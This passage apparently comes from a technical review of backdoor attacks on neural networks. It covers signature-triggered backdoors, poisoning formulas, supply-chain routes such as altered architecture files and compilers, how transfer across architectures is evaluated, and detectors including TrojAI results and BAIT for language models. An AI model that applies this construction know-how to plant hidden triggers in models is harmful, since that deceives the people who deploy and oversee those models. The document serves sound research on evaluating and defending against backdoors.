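*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents the most general construction, which applies to any classifier. A digital signature triggers the backdoor. Someone with a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, but forging one without the secret key is computationally infeasible. The backdoored model checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If so, it gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives its normal one. Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe the version for neural networks as an extra component that checks the signature without depending on particular weights.

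In the switch equation, $h$ is now the signature check, and $f$ can be anything. A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored and original models disagree. No experiment could give the attacker this guarantee, but it doesn't cover a tester who opens the model and sees the extra component. Each signature belongs to one message, so the trigger differs for each input, and every bit of it must arrive correctly. The attack therefore suits a file uploaded to a website far better than a sticker on a road sign.

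### What the attacker has to be able to change

All these attacks require write access to the model or to the software that builds and runs it. The attacker may be the model's publisher, an employee, the hosting company or someone who has broken into one of their systems. Someone who can only add images to a training set can't use them. Subnet replacement, which overwrites part of a network without changing its architecture, requires the same access.

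Such access is hard to get but not unrealistic. In late December 2022, an attacker compromised a package used by PyTorch's nightly builds, and Langford and colleagues report that many users had to reinstall the software. In their own, more modest scenario, a driver who often uses a private road uploads an altered number-plate reader to a public model library, and the road's owner downloads it. The owner fine-tunes the reader on local pictures, but it still misreads the driver's plate whenever there is a sticker beside it.

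With TrojanNet, the attacker has to alter every finished model they want to control. They need to alter an architecture file only once, and everyone who trains from it then gets the backdoor, even if the attacker never sees their data or weights. A compromised compiler could add a backdoor even to models whose owners wrote the architecture and trained it themselves.

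## Testing whether an attack carries across architectures

Unlike an added component such as TrojanNet, poisoned data works only if the victim's own layers learn the backdoor from it. It isn't possible to tell from the design of the data alone whether they will, so a claim that a poisoning attack carries across architectures needs an experiment. The result can depend heavily on details that have little to do with the attack.

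### Four attacks outside their original settings

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, rebuilt the original tests of four poisoning attacks and then changed one part of each test at a time.

The simplest of the four, feature collision, has no trigger and makes a network misread one particular picture, $x_t$. The attacker starts from a correctly labelled picture $x_b$ of another class and computes

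$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_x \; \| h(x) - h(x_t) \|^2 + \beta \, \| x - x_b \|^2,$$

where $h(x)$ is again the features that a network produces for $x$. The first term gives the poisoned picture nearly the same features as $x_t$, the second keeps it looking like $x_b$, and $\beta$ sets the balance.

Hidden-trigger poisoning turns this into a backdoor. The attacker takes a picture $x_s$ from the class they want the network to misread, adds the trigger $p$, and computes

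$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_x \; \| h(x) - h(x_s + p) \|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \| x - x_b \|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

so that no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. In the road-sign example, $x_b$ is a speed limit sign and $x_s + p$ is a stop sign with the yellow square. The poisoned picture looks like an ordinary speed limit sign and has the correct label, and the square appears nowhere in the training set. But the network learns to associate the features of a stop sign with a square with the answer "speed limit".

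The other two attacks were the convex polytope, which is the forerunner of Bullseye Polytope, and the clean-label backdoor, which adds a visible trigger to hard-to-recognise pictures.

The original experiments on these attacks included few trials. The hidden-trigger paper reported ten on CIFAR-10, and the convex polytope paper always used the same two classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per setting. In each trial, they randomly picked one of ten trained copies of the network, a target picture and the pictures to alter, then recorded whether the attack succeeded. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10.

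| Setting | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original paper | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Normalised and augmented data, SGD optimiser | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Victim's architecture not used in crafting | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

Training details mattered as much as architecture. The original tests of feature collision and the convex polytope used the Adam optimiser, with no data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training pictures). Most people who train convolutional networks use augmentation and a different optimiser, SGD. Normalising and augmenting the data while keeping Adam cut feature collision to 42% and the convex polytope to 37%. Switching to SGD then lowered the convex polytope to 12% but raised feature collision to 51%, a change small enough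 to be chance. (The paper's text gives 19.09% for the convex polytope, not the 12% in its table.)

In the lower rows, the convex polytope attack stayed at 88% on ResNet-18 and the clean-label backdoor stayed at 86%, but neither figure is a sign of robustness. The convex polytope attack was already tested on ResNet-18 originally, and the original test of the clean-label backdoor already used poison crafted on one architecture to attack another. Feature collision and the hidden trigger attack were both first tested on variants of AlexNet, which few people would use today, and both fell sharply on ResNet-18.

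Could the hidden trigger's drop from 69% to 18% be luck? For a success rate $\hat{p}$ over $N$ independent trials, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{N}},$$

which gives $\sqrt{0.69 \times 0.31/100}$, or 4.6 percentage points, for the original setting and $\sqrt{0.18 \times 0.82/100}$, or 3.8 points, for ResNet-18. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{4.6^2 + 3.8^2}$, about 6.0 points. The drop is 51 points, or 8.5 standard errors, and chance alone seldom produces a difference of more than two.

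The 18% almost certainly comes from poison crafted on ResNet-18 itself, so it isn't a transfer result. When Schwarzschild and colleagues crafted the poison on AlexNet and trained a ResNet-18 on it, the success rate was 2%. Most of the fall from 69% happened because ResNet-18 was harder to poison in this way. Moving the poison between architectures then cut the success rate from 18% to 2%, a retention of 2/18, or 0.11.

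A rate as low as 2% is imprecise, however. When fewer than five trials succeed, Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the usual standard error estimate unreliable and use the largest possible standard error instead, which is 5 percentage points for 100 trials.

### Running the test

The evaluator first records what the attacker reuses, whether poisoned data, training code or a component, and saves a copy that stays unchanged throughout the test. The record also includes any steps allowed for fitting the attack to the host model, such as deleting TrojanNet outputs for which the host has no label. Schwarzschild and colleagues apply a version of this rule on their public leaderboard, where anyone who submits an attack must put the poisoned datasets online so that others can check the results without making new poison.

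*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar rule for adversarial examples. The attacker may do anything to the stand-in but gets no gradients or answers from the target and may not adapt the attack to it. An attacker who tries five triggers on the target and keeps the best breaks the rule, even if the same final trigger appears in every row of the table.

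The victims come next, and the evaluator should choose architectures that the attacker did not use in crafting. The difference can be very large. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' standardised CIFAR-10 test, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials on the network the attacker had, but in only 8.5% on average on two others. (The test gives the attacker a single stand-in, whereas the inventors of Bullseye Polytope recommended several.)

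The victim models should also come from different architecture families. For images, that means at least one convolutional network and one transformer, and perhaps a newer design such as Vision Mamba, which replaces attention with a module that processes image patches in sequence.

An architecture's name doesn't always show which family it behaves like. *BadViM* (2025), which describes a backdoor attack on Vision Mamba, also tests MambaOut, which lacks Mamba's sequence module and works more like a convolutional network. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) tests attacks on segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a picture. The attacks worked about as well on Swin-T, a transformer, as on the convolutional ConvNeXt-T, and slightly less well on two other transformers, ViT-B and DeiT-S. The paper's explanation is that Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T extract features in similar ways. A test with Swin-T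 as its only transformer could therefore overstate how well an attack carries over to transformers. Model size also matters, since a poisoned dataset can backdoor a large vision transformer and leave a small one unaffected.

The evaluator then fixes the poisoning budget, which a percentage alone doesn't fully specify. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison rate at 1% while they enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. Either attack could therefore look stronger, depending on the size of the dataset. The number of poisoned examples, the size of the whole training set and the number of examples in each class all need to be the same for every victim.

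The poisoning budget should also be one that an attacker could plausibly have. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results, depending on the class. An attacker who controlled 10% of one class in a thousand-class dataset like ImageNet would control only 0.01% of the whole dataset.

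Preprocessing is harder to hold constant because architectures expect pictures of different sizes. In *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues stamped a 3×3-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 pictures, then enlarged the pictures from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels for a vision transformer. This made the trigger 21 pixels wide, larger than one of the transformer's 16-pixel patches. This order is reasonable and leaves the poisoned pictures themselves unchanged, but stamping a 3-pixel trigger after the enlargement would have been a much harder test. The evaluator should record the order of these steps and any random cropping.

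Wu and colleagues used the same training settings for every architecture, which makes the comparison simple but may suit some networks better than others. An evaluator could instead tune each architecture for clean accuracy, as a competent victim would. That seems more realistic for a claim about real victims, provided the evaluator finishes tuning before looking at any attack success rate.

Each victim then needs several training runs from different random starting weights. A common mistake is to treat the number of test pictures, rather than the number of runs, as the sample size. If one trained network misreads half of 9,000 triggered pictures, the standard error is about half a percentage point, but this describes only that network. Suppose five runs give rates of 95%, 90%, 88%, 15% and 92%. Their mean is 76%, with a standard error of about 15 points, and readers need to know about the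 run at 15%. If the attacker picks pictures to poison at random, the evaluator should also test several frozen batches, since Wu and colleagues note that success can vary a lot with the choice of pictures.

For every run, the evaluator measures the ASR and the clean accuracy, and compares both with those of a clean model of the same architecture, trained in the same way on unpoisoned data. Comparing clean accuracy between architectures would be misleading, because it varies widely even without an attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' clean models ranged from 44.94% for VGG19-BN to 76.98% for the transformer ViT-B/16.

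Testing the trigger on the clean model also measures how often it appears to work without a backdoor. This control matters most for strong or untargeted triggers. Wang and colleagues warn that a large alteration can lower accuracy on many models simply by damaging the image, which can be mistaken for transfer. They also score attacks only on inputs that every model compared classifies correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks.

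Finally, the evaluator reports every architecture separately and names the worst one. Schwarzschild and colleagues' results for Witches' Brew, a triggerless attack that uses gradient matching like Sleeper Agent, show why. They gave the attacker a ResNet-18 and trained the victims from scratch. The attack succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. The average, 26%, is close to the MobileNetV2 rate but far from the other two.

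If the poison came from a stand-in, the evaluator also needs runs with poison crafted on each victim's own architecture to calculate retention. Wang and colleagues use the same ratio for adversarial examples. They also found that examples can transfer poorly between two copies of one architecture if only one copy was trained to resist such attacks. So low retention doesn't prove that the layers are responsible unless the evaluator kept the training comparable.

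### What current benchmarks report

BackdoorBench is the largest public comparison of backdoor attacks and defences discussed here. Its 2024 version covers 11,492 attack-defence pairings across four architectures, four datasets and five poison rates. The part that compares architectures directly is much smaller, covering five attacks on three convolutional networks (PreActResNet-18, VGG19-BN and ConvNeXt-tiny) at a poison rate of 1%.

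Wu and colleagues found that the blended trigger had a similar ASR on all three networks and that BadNets did especially well on VGG19-BN. In their tests, three "dynamic" attacks that change each picture differently (SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack) generally did worse on VGG19-BN than on the other two networks.

To look for a reason, Wu and colleagues fed each network an equal mix of clean and triggered images. For each neuron, they found the images that activated it most and measured what share of them were triggered. A layer's score is the highest share among its neurons. The scores closely followed the ASR. On VGG19-BN they varied widely and were sometimes low even in the last layers, while on the other two networks they were steadier. VGG19-BN has no residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, and Wu and colleagues suggest that these shortcuts amplify the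 backdoor's signal. They call this preliminary, and a comparison of only three networks that differ in many other ways can't confirm it.

The five attacks also provide different kinds of evidence. BadNets, the blended trigger and SSBA only poison data, so success on three networks suggests that the data can be reused. In WaNet and BppAttack, the attacker also controls training, so the same result shows only that the attacker can repeat the procedure. None of the five needs a stand-in classifier, so the comparison can't measure retention.

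There is less evidence on transformers. In the 2022 supplement, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on poisoned CIFAR-10 and found a very high ASR for every attack they tried. The poison rate was 10%, though, so the result doesn't show whether the attacks would work at lower rates.

A more recent survey suggests that most researchers test too few kinds of network. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) examined 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. Most used one to three types of model, usually including a ResNet. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. The figures for attack papers may differ, but attack and defence papers largely use the same networks and datasets.

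Abad and colleagues then ran over 3,000 experiments of their own on ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, with five attacks and poison rates from 0.5% to 20%. They also included a rate of zero to see how a defence affects a model without a backdoor. They recommend prioritising models from different families over a larger number of models, which applies equally to testing attacks.

### Five errors and how to spot them

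| Error | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Refitting the attack for each victim | The attacker optimises the trigger, crafts the poison or runs the training afresh for every row |
| Testing only related networks | All the victims are convolutional, or are different sizes of one design |
| Averaging away a failure | The paper gives a mean but no lowest value |
| Changing the poison rate between victims | A caption or an appendix gives a different rate for one architecture |
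| Counting images already in the target class | A clean model has an ASR close to one divided by the number of classes |

Refitting, as in Sleeper Agent's grey-box tests, is the hardest error to spot in a table of results. Readers can look for it in the description of the attacker, especially in the words "white-box" and "grey-box".

An average ASR becomes more misleading as more related networks are tested. If an attack has an ASR of 95% on each of five ResNets and 10% on one transformer, its average is 81%. Adding a sixth ResNet with the same 95% ASR would raise the average to 83%, although the attack would be no more general.

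Changing the poison rate may make sense within a study, as it did when Zhu and colleagues raised theirs for the small transformers. But it is a mistake to later compare the 10% result directly with 1% results for other networks.

The effect of counting target-class images depends on how many classes there are. With $C$ equally large classes, let $s$ be the true ASR on the other classes and $r$ the share of triggered target-class images that the network puts in the target class. The reported rate is then

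$$\frac{(C-1)\,s + r}{C}.$$

With a true ASR of 40% and an $r$ of 95%, the reported rate is 45.5% for ten classes and 67.5% for two. If the trigger does nothing, the reported rates are 9.5% and 47.5%. The mistake therefore inflates the reported rate far more for failed attacks than for successful ones, which makes it particularly harmful when testing whether an attack fails on some architecture.

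### A worked example

Suppose a paper reports a "model-agnostic" clean-label backdoor with an average ASR of 73% on six architectures. The following results are invented and use CIFAR-10 as the dataset. Each figure is the mean of five similar runs, and clean accuracy is always within 0.3 points of a clean model's.

| Victim | Poison crafted on | Poison rate | ASR | ASR on a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
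| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 1% | 93% | 10% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 1% | 84% | 10% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | 1% | 79% | 10% |
| VGG16 | VGG16 | 1% | 88% | 10% |
| Vision transformer | ResNet-18 | 5% | 82% | 10% |
| Vision Mamba | ResNet-18 | 1% | 14% | 10% |

The last column shows a counting error. A trigger should have almost no effect on a clean model, but a ten-class dataset would produce a rate of 10% if the researchers had included target-class images. Correcting for this lowers the rates for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 by only about two percentage points. For Vision Mamba, with $r$ at 95%, the true ASR is $(10 \times 14 - 95)/9$, or 5%, compared with 0.6% for the clean model, so the poison has some effect but the attack has failed.

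Only three rows test whether the ResNet-18 poison transfers to other architectures at the stated budget of 1%. Of the other rows, the ResNet-18 row tests the poison on the architecture it came from, and the VGG16 row uses different poison. The transformer row uses ResNet-18 poison but five times as much, so readers may wonder whether the attack failed at 1%.

The attack works well on two of the three remaining victims, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, but fails on Vision Mamba. ResNet-50 is a larger version of the stand-in, and DenseNet-121 is another convolutional network with many shortcuts between layers. Vision Mamba is the only one of the three from another family. The table has no results for poison crafted on these three architectures, so retention can't be calculated for any of them. This leaves it unclear whether the poison transferred badly to Vision Mamba or Vision Mamba is hard to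 poison.

The results support the claim that poison crafted on ResNet-18 also works on two related convolutional networks when it makes up 1% of the training set, but not the claim that the attack is model-agnostic. The average of 73% should be ignored. The most useful next experiments would be to train VGG16 and the vision transformer on the original ResNet-18 poison at 1%, and to craft poison on Vision Mamba itself.

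## Detecting and removing backdoors across architectures

Defences, like attacks, can be specific to an architecture. A detector developed on one family of networks may do no better than guessing on another. Its user can't easily tell, because the detector gives the same result when it misses a backdoor as when the model is clean.

### Four ways to look for a backdoor

Someone who has the training data can look for poison in it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* mentions two methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, that look for examples with unusual features. In the road-sign example, the poisoned "speed limit" class holds many real speed limit signs and a few stop signs with a yellow square. A network trained on this data gives both groups the same answer for different reasons, so their features tend to form separate clusters. The spectral method finds the direction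 $v$ in which the features of a class vary most, and scores each picture by

$$s_i = \bigl((h(x_i) - \bar{h}) \cdot v\bigr)^2,$$

where $h(x_i)$ is the picture's features and $\bar{h}$ is the class average. The defender discards the pictures with the highest scores and trains again.

The features come from one network, so the result may not hold for others. A defender who filtered Zhu and colleagues' poisoned data with one of their smaller vision transformers might well find nothing and then train the largest, which learns the backdoor.

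Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, needs the finished model and usually a few clean pictures. For each class $t$, the defender searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that turn pictures of other classes into $t$:

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_i L\bigl(f((1-m)\,x_i + m\,p),\, t\bigr) + \lambda \|m\|_1.$$

The mask sets how much of each pixel to replace, and the last term keeps the mask small. Making a clean network read every sign as "speed limit" usually takes a large alteration, but a small square is enough in a backdoored one. A class that needs a much smaller mask than the others is therefore suspicious.

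Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model. The defender collects models known to be clean or backdoored, summarises their weights (for instance, by the average and extremes of each layer) and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Reese and colleagues describe a simpler version that uses only the last layer. In many networks the features entering that layer are never negative, so a backdoor that sends any picture with the trigger to the target class tends to produce unusually large positive weights for that class. The defender adds up the weights for each class and looks for an outlier.

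Finally, the defender can list the network's operations and compare them with those in a trusted copy of the architecture. Extra branches, unfamiliar operations and direct paths from the image to the output need an explanation.

| Kind of attack | Filtering data | Reconstructing the trigger | Analysing weights | Inspecting the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to one network | Misses it: the training data is clean | Can find a small trigger | Can find it, most easily beside the original model | Misses it: the layers are unchanged |
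| Fixed-trigger data | Can find it | Can find a small trigger | Can find it | Misses it |
| Data made with another model | Harder: the labels are right and the trigger may be absent | Can find a small trigger | Can find it | Misses it |
| Training code | Misses it: the code makes the poison during training | Can find a small trigger | Can find it | Misses it in the finished model |
| Added component or structure | Misses it | Unreliable | Misses a detector that has no weights | Can find it, given a trusted original |

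Trigger reconstruction is unreliable for structural backdoors because it usually follows gradients. A trigger detector built from logic gates gives the same output for nearly every small change to the pixels, so the gradient does not show which changes would lead to the trigger. The search can also miss a backdoor like Sleeper Agent's, which redirects inputs from only one class, if it looks only for patterns that work on every class.

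### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA's TrojAI programme tested backdoor detectors on models that the detectors' developers had never seen. For each round, the evaluators trained a batch of models, put backdoors in some and split the batch into three. They published one part and identified which of its models had backdoors. The other two parts, a test set and a holdout set, stayed on a server at NIST. Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours, and the server ran it on the test set. The evaluators kept the holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set by trial and error. In some later rounds, they published only one clean and one backdoored model.

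The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Answering 50% every time scores about 0.69, and the target was half that. Teams spent a lot of effort adjusting their stated probabilities, so the programme switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

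The table compares the AUC of one kind of weight analysis, a linear classifier applied to the raw weights, with the best listed result for trigger reconstruction in the same round.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in pictures, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Classifying pictures, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Finding objects in pictures, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
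| Crossing a fixed grid, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crossing a random grid, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Neither method was best in every case. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger reconstruction was arguably more successful over the whole programme, especially as models grew. They found that weight analysis was quick and worked best on smaller models with plenty of labelled examples to learn from, but was less effective on large, complex ones. The table can't show that size was the reason, because the networks that crossed the grids were small. In the February 2023 round, the variety of triggers may have mattered more, because different triggers can change the weights in different ways.

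They explain the effect of size by spare capacity. A network that needs nearly all its weights for a hard task has little room for a backdoor, so the backdoor's effect on the weights stands out. A very large network with an easy task has many weights that hardly matter, and the changes can go unnoticed among them. One result from September 2022 fits this explanation. The better detectors were correct on 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of models with more. But those detectors used several methods, and the number of classes is only a rough measure of task difficulty.

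The order of neurons also complicates weight analysis, because it varies between networks trained from different random starts. Sorting each layer's weights by value before comparing them removes this problem. For vision transformers trained from scratch on road signs, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. But sorting discards each weight's position, which is useful information when all the models started from the same published weights. For vision transformers in the September 2022 round, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.81. Whether sorting helps therefore depends on how the victim trained the model, even when the architecture is the same.

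A linear classifier of raw weights can't be applied directly to a new architecture, because the new network has a different number of weights. One team avoided this problem by summarising each layer as a histogram and ignoring the order of the layers. Their detector could accept unfamiliar networks, but in September 2022 its AUC was only 0.68.

Trigger reconstruction avoids much of this because it tests what the model does. It can also recover the trigger, which is better evidence than a suspicious score. But it is slow and works best when the trigger is small and always the same. It can also raise false alarms, since clean networks learn shortcuts too, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans", and an attacker may also be able to exploit them.

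Some trigger reconstruction methods also need labelled models. TopoTrigger, one of the programme's tools, reconstructs many candidate triggers and then uses a trained classifier to check whether they resemble a real trigger. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of models it was trained on.

### Language models

Searching for the trigger is much harder in language models because so many phrases are possible. BAIT, a tool from the Purdue University team, searches for the attacker's output instead. If an attacker has trained a model to produce a fixed sentence, then once the first token of that sentence is in place, each following token is very likely, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a starting point and looks for a continuation that stays unusually probable across many ordinary prompts.

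In tests on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, the method's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older search methods. The models included four architectures from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The method also scored 1.00 in a TrojAI round of only 12 models. It relies on a fixed target sentence, so it should be much less useful against a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish or switch to German.

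Detectors were less successful in the October 2024 round, which used models trained to follow instructions. Every detector had an AUC below 0.6. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract topic instead of a particular phrase.

### Did the detectors overfit?

The evaluators looked for two kinds of overfitting. A detector might memorise the published models and do badly on hidden ones from the same round, or it might do well on both sets in its own round but fail on other rounds.

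In the February 2021 image round, one team's early submissions overfit the published models, scoring very well on them and poorly on both hidden sets. Later versions did worse on the published models and better on the hidden sets, which suggests the team had reduced the overfitting. Teams' scores were not much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they had probably not overfit the test set through repeated submissions.

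To look for the second problem, the evaluators ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on one another's models. Many did well only on their own round. The Purdue team's detectors improved over time. Those from the August 2020 round did poorly on the February 2021 models, but some from February 2021 did well on both rounds and reasonably well on the one in between. All three rounds had the same task, so this was a fairly easy test. Adapting their detectors from images to text took the teams substantial extra work.

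In the February 2021 round, the model's architecture changed the accuracy of the better detectors by only about half a percentage point on average. This analysis left out detectors that had done badly overall, and an average can hide large differences. In September 2022, one team's detectors correctly classified 95% of ResNet-50 models, 77% of vision transformers and 67% of MobileNetV2 models. The published models for that round included all three architectures, so these figures don't measure accuracy on architectures that are new to a detector.

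### Architectures the detector has never met

*ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether backdoor detectors work across architectures, using detectors that send a model a fixed set of inputs, called queries, and examine only its output probabilities. To build such a detector, the defender trains many clean and backdoored models, then adjusts the queries and a small classifier together until the classifier can tell the two groups apart by their outputs. The detector doesn't need the model's weights, so it might seem to work on any architecture.

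The existing backdoor detector MNTD had a high AUC on the three architectures used to train it but was close to guessing on three others. The table compares its results with those of ArcGen, a detector that Yang and colleagues designed to fix this problem. Both were tested on German road-sign classifiers with BadNets backdoors.

| Architecture | Used to train the detector? | MNTD | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
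| Small convolutional network | yes | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SENet18 | yes | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | yes | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | no | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | no | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB0 | no | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Clean models with different architectures give different probabilities for the same queries. This is a problem for MNTD because its classifier learns to recognize backdoors by contrast with the outputs of clean models from three architectures, and a clean model with a new architecture gives different outputs.

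ArcGen adds a few layers that process the probabilities before the classifier receives them. If $q$ is the set of queries and $m(q)$ the model's answers, these alignment layers compute features $e = a(m(q))$. A second classifier, the discriminator, tries to work out from $e$ which architecture the model has. The defender trains the discriminator to reduce its loss, $L_{\text{arch}}$, while choosing the queries, the alignment layers and the backdoor classifier to minimise

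$$L_{\text{backdoor}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{arch}}.$$

Because of the minus sign, training favors features that reveal the backdoor but hide the architecture. Another loss pulls together the features of models that have the same trigger and target but different architectures. During training, the defender also randomly sets some of the models' weights to zero to imitate a wider range of networks.

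The alignment layers are essential. When Yang and colleagues moved them into the backdoor classifier, so that the discriminator worked on the raw probabilities, the AUC over all six architectures fell from 0.87 to 0.54. Keeping the layers but removing both alignment losses lowered the AUC on MobileNetV2 from 0.94 to 0.59.

ArcGen's largest reported gain, 42.5 percentage points, was on MobileNetV2 with a blended trigger, where the AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.97. Such gains don't extend to every network. EfficientNetB0's AUC in the table is still poor, but it rose to 0.90 when MobileNetV2 replaced the small convolutional network in the detector's training. Yang and colleagues tried eight combinations of training architectures. The six that included MobileNetV2 all gave an AUC of at least 0.73 on EfficientNetB0, and the two without it gave 0.49 and 0.62. EfficientNet uses building blocks derived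 from MobileNetV2's, so the detector may have done better partly because it had trained on a similar architecture. Sleeper Agent likewise worked better on ResNet-18 when its stand-ins included ResNet-34.

A harder test applied ArcGen, trained only on convolutional networks, to vision transformers. On ten ImageNet classes, its AUC against BadNets was between 0.80 and 0.88 on three transformers, while MM-BD, a rule-based detector, scored between 0.47 and 0.53. When the defender's models were trained on ten classes different from the victim's, ArcGen's AUC on the transformers fell to between 0.73 and 0.81. Scores in that range are useful for ranking suspicious models but too low to establish that any particular model is clean.

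This generality requires a lot of training. For the road signs, the defender had to train 512 models on each of three architectures. ArcGen also detects only backdoors that affect the model's answers to its queries. A structural backdoor with an exact trigger detector doesn't change the model's answers to inputs without the trigger, so ArcGen would almost certainly miss it.

### Why vision transformers need different defences

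*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) starts from BackdoorBench results showing that defences that work well on convolutional networks do much worse on vision transformers. Many of these defences look for particular neurons or channels that respond to the trigger. In a transformer, each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. A feature can be a direction in the residual stream, spread over hundreds of numbers, so there may be no single neuron to find. This plausibly explains the gap, although the study didn't test it by comparing the two kinds of network.

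Instead, Karayalçin and colleagues looked for the direction itself. They took pairs of pictures, one clean ($x$) and one with the trigger ($x_t$), and averaged the difference between their internal values at layer $l$:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum \left(x_t^l - x^l\right).$$

They picked the layer where this direction had most influence on the backdoor, scaled the direction to length 1 and removed it from every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

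$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r\,r^{\top} W.$$

Since $r^{\top} r = 1$, it follows that $r^{\top} W_{\text{new}} = 0$, so the altered layers can no longer write anything along $r$.

Across 33 backdoored models, this cut the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The models classified 64.7% of triggered pictures correctly, up from 2.1%. The ASR fell below 5% in every case except one, a blended trigger on CIFAR-100, where the defense failed.

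This shows that a backdoor in a vision transformer can be compact enough to remove cleanly. The method isn't yet a usable defence, because the defender must already know the trigger. Trigger reconstruction could in principle supply it, but the study didn't test this.

Karayalçin and colleagues also propose a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any data. For each class, it measures how strongly the early layers write in the direction that the final layer uses to identify that class, and it flags the model if one class scores far above the rest. It takes about a minute per model. It easily found WaNet and BppAttack, which alter the whole picture slightly, but had borderline results on SSBA and failed completely on patches. Existing defences for vision transformers, which look for odd attention patterns, find patches but miss triggers spread over the picture, so a defender who doesn't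 know the trigger would need both.

### Removing a backdoor

Removal has to preserve the model's normal abilities as well as stop the attack, so TrojAI scored it by "fidelity":

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

A method that cuts the ASR from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. Reese and colleagues reproduce a leaderboard for language models on which the best of seven entries scored 0.52. A low ASR after treatment may not last. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* cites work in which pruned or otherwise cleaned models quickly regained a high ASR after exposure to a little more poisoned data.

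Structural backdoors are even harder for these methods to remove because they survive retraining from scratch. Pruning usually deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. It can disable a simple structural backdoor if it cuts the path that carries the signal, but it leaves the backdoor's fixed operations in place.

Graph inspection can find the operations an attacker has added to a network, and deleting them removes the backdoor. Inspection works best when the attacker has added one obvious branch to a well-known network. If the malicious logic is spread over many layers, each part may look harmless, and a new architecture may have no trusted original to compare with. Checking the source code misses anything that a compiler or export tool adds later, so the inspection has to cover the file that will run.

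Formal verification offers stronger guarantees within narrow limits. A solver can prove that no input within a small distance of a given picture activates a suspicious branch. But a sticker can change a few pixels so much that the altered picture falls well outside that distance. The calculations also become impractical for large networks.

TrojAI provides no evidence on how well any of this works, because it never ran a round on structural backdoors. Reese and colleagues say they left these out because a buyer can check a network's definition fairly easily against published architectures. That may be optimistic, given how often people missed the backdoors in Langford and colleagues' short code-reading test. The programme's own report describes Round 15 as a test of question-answering models, although *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* states that this round introduced structural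 backdoors.

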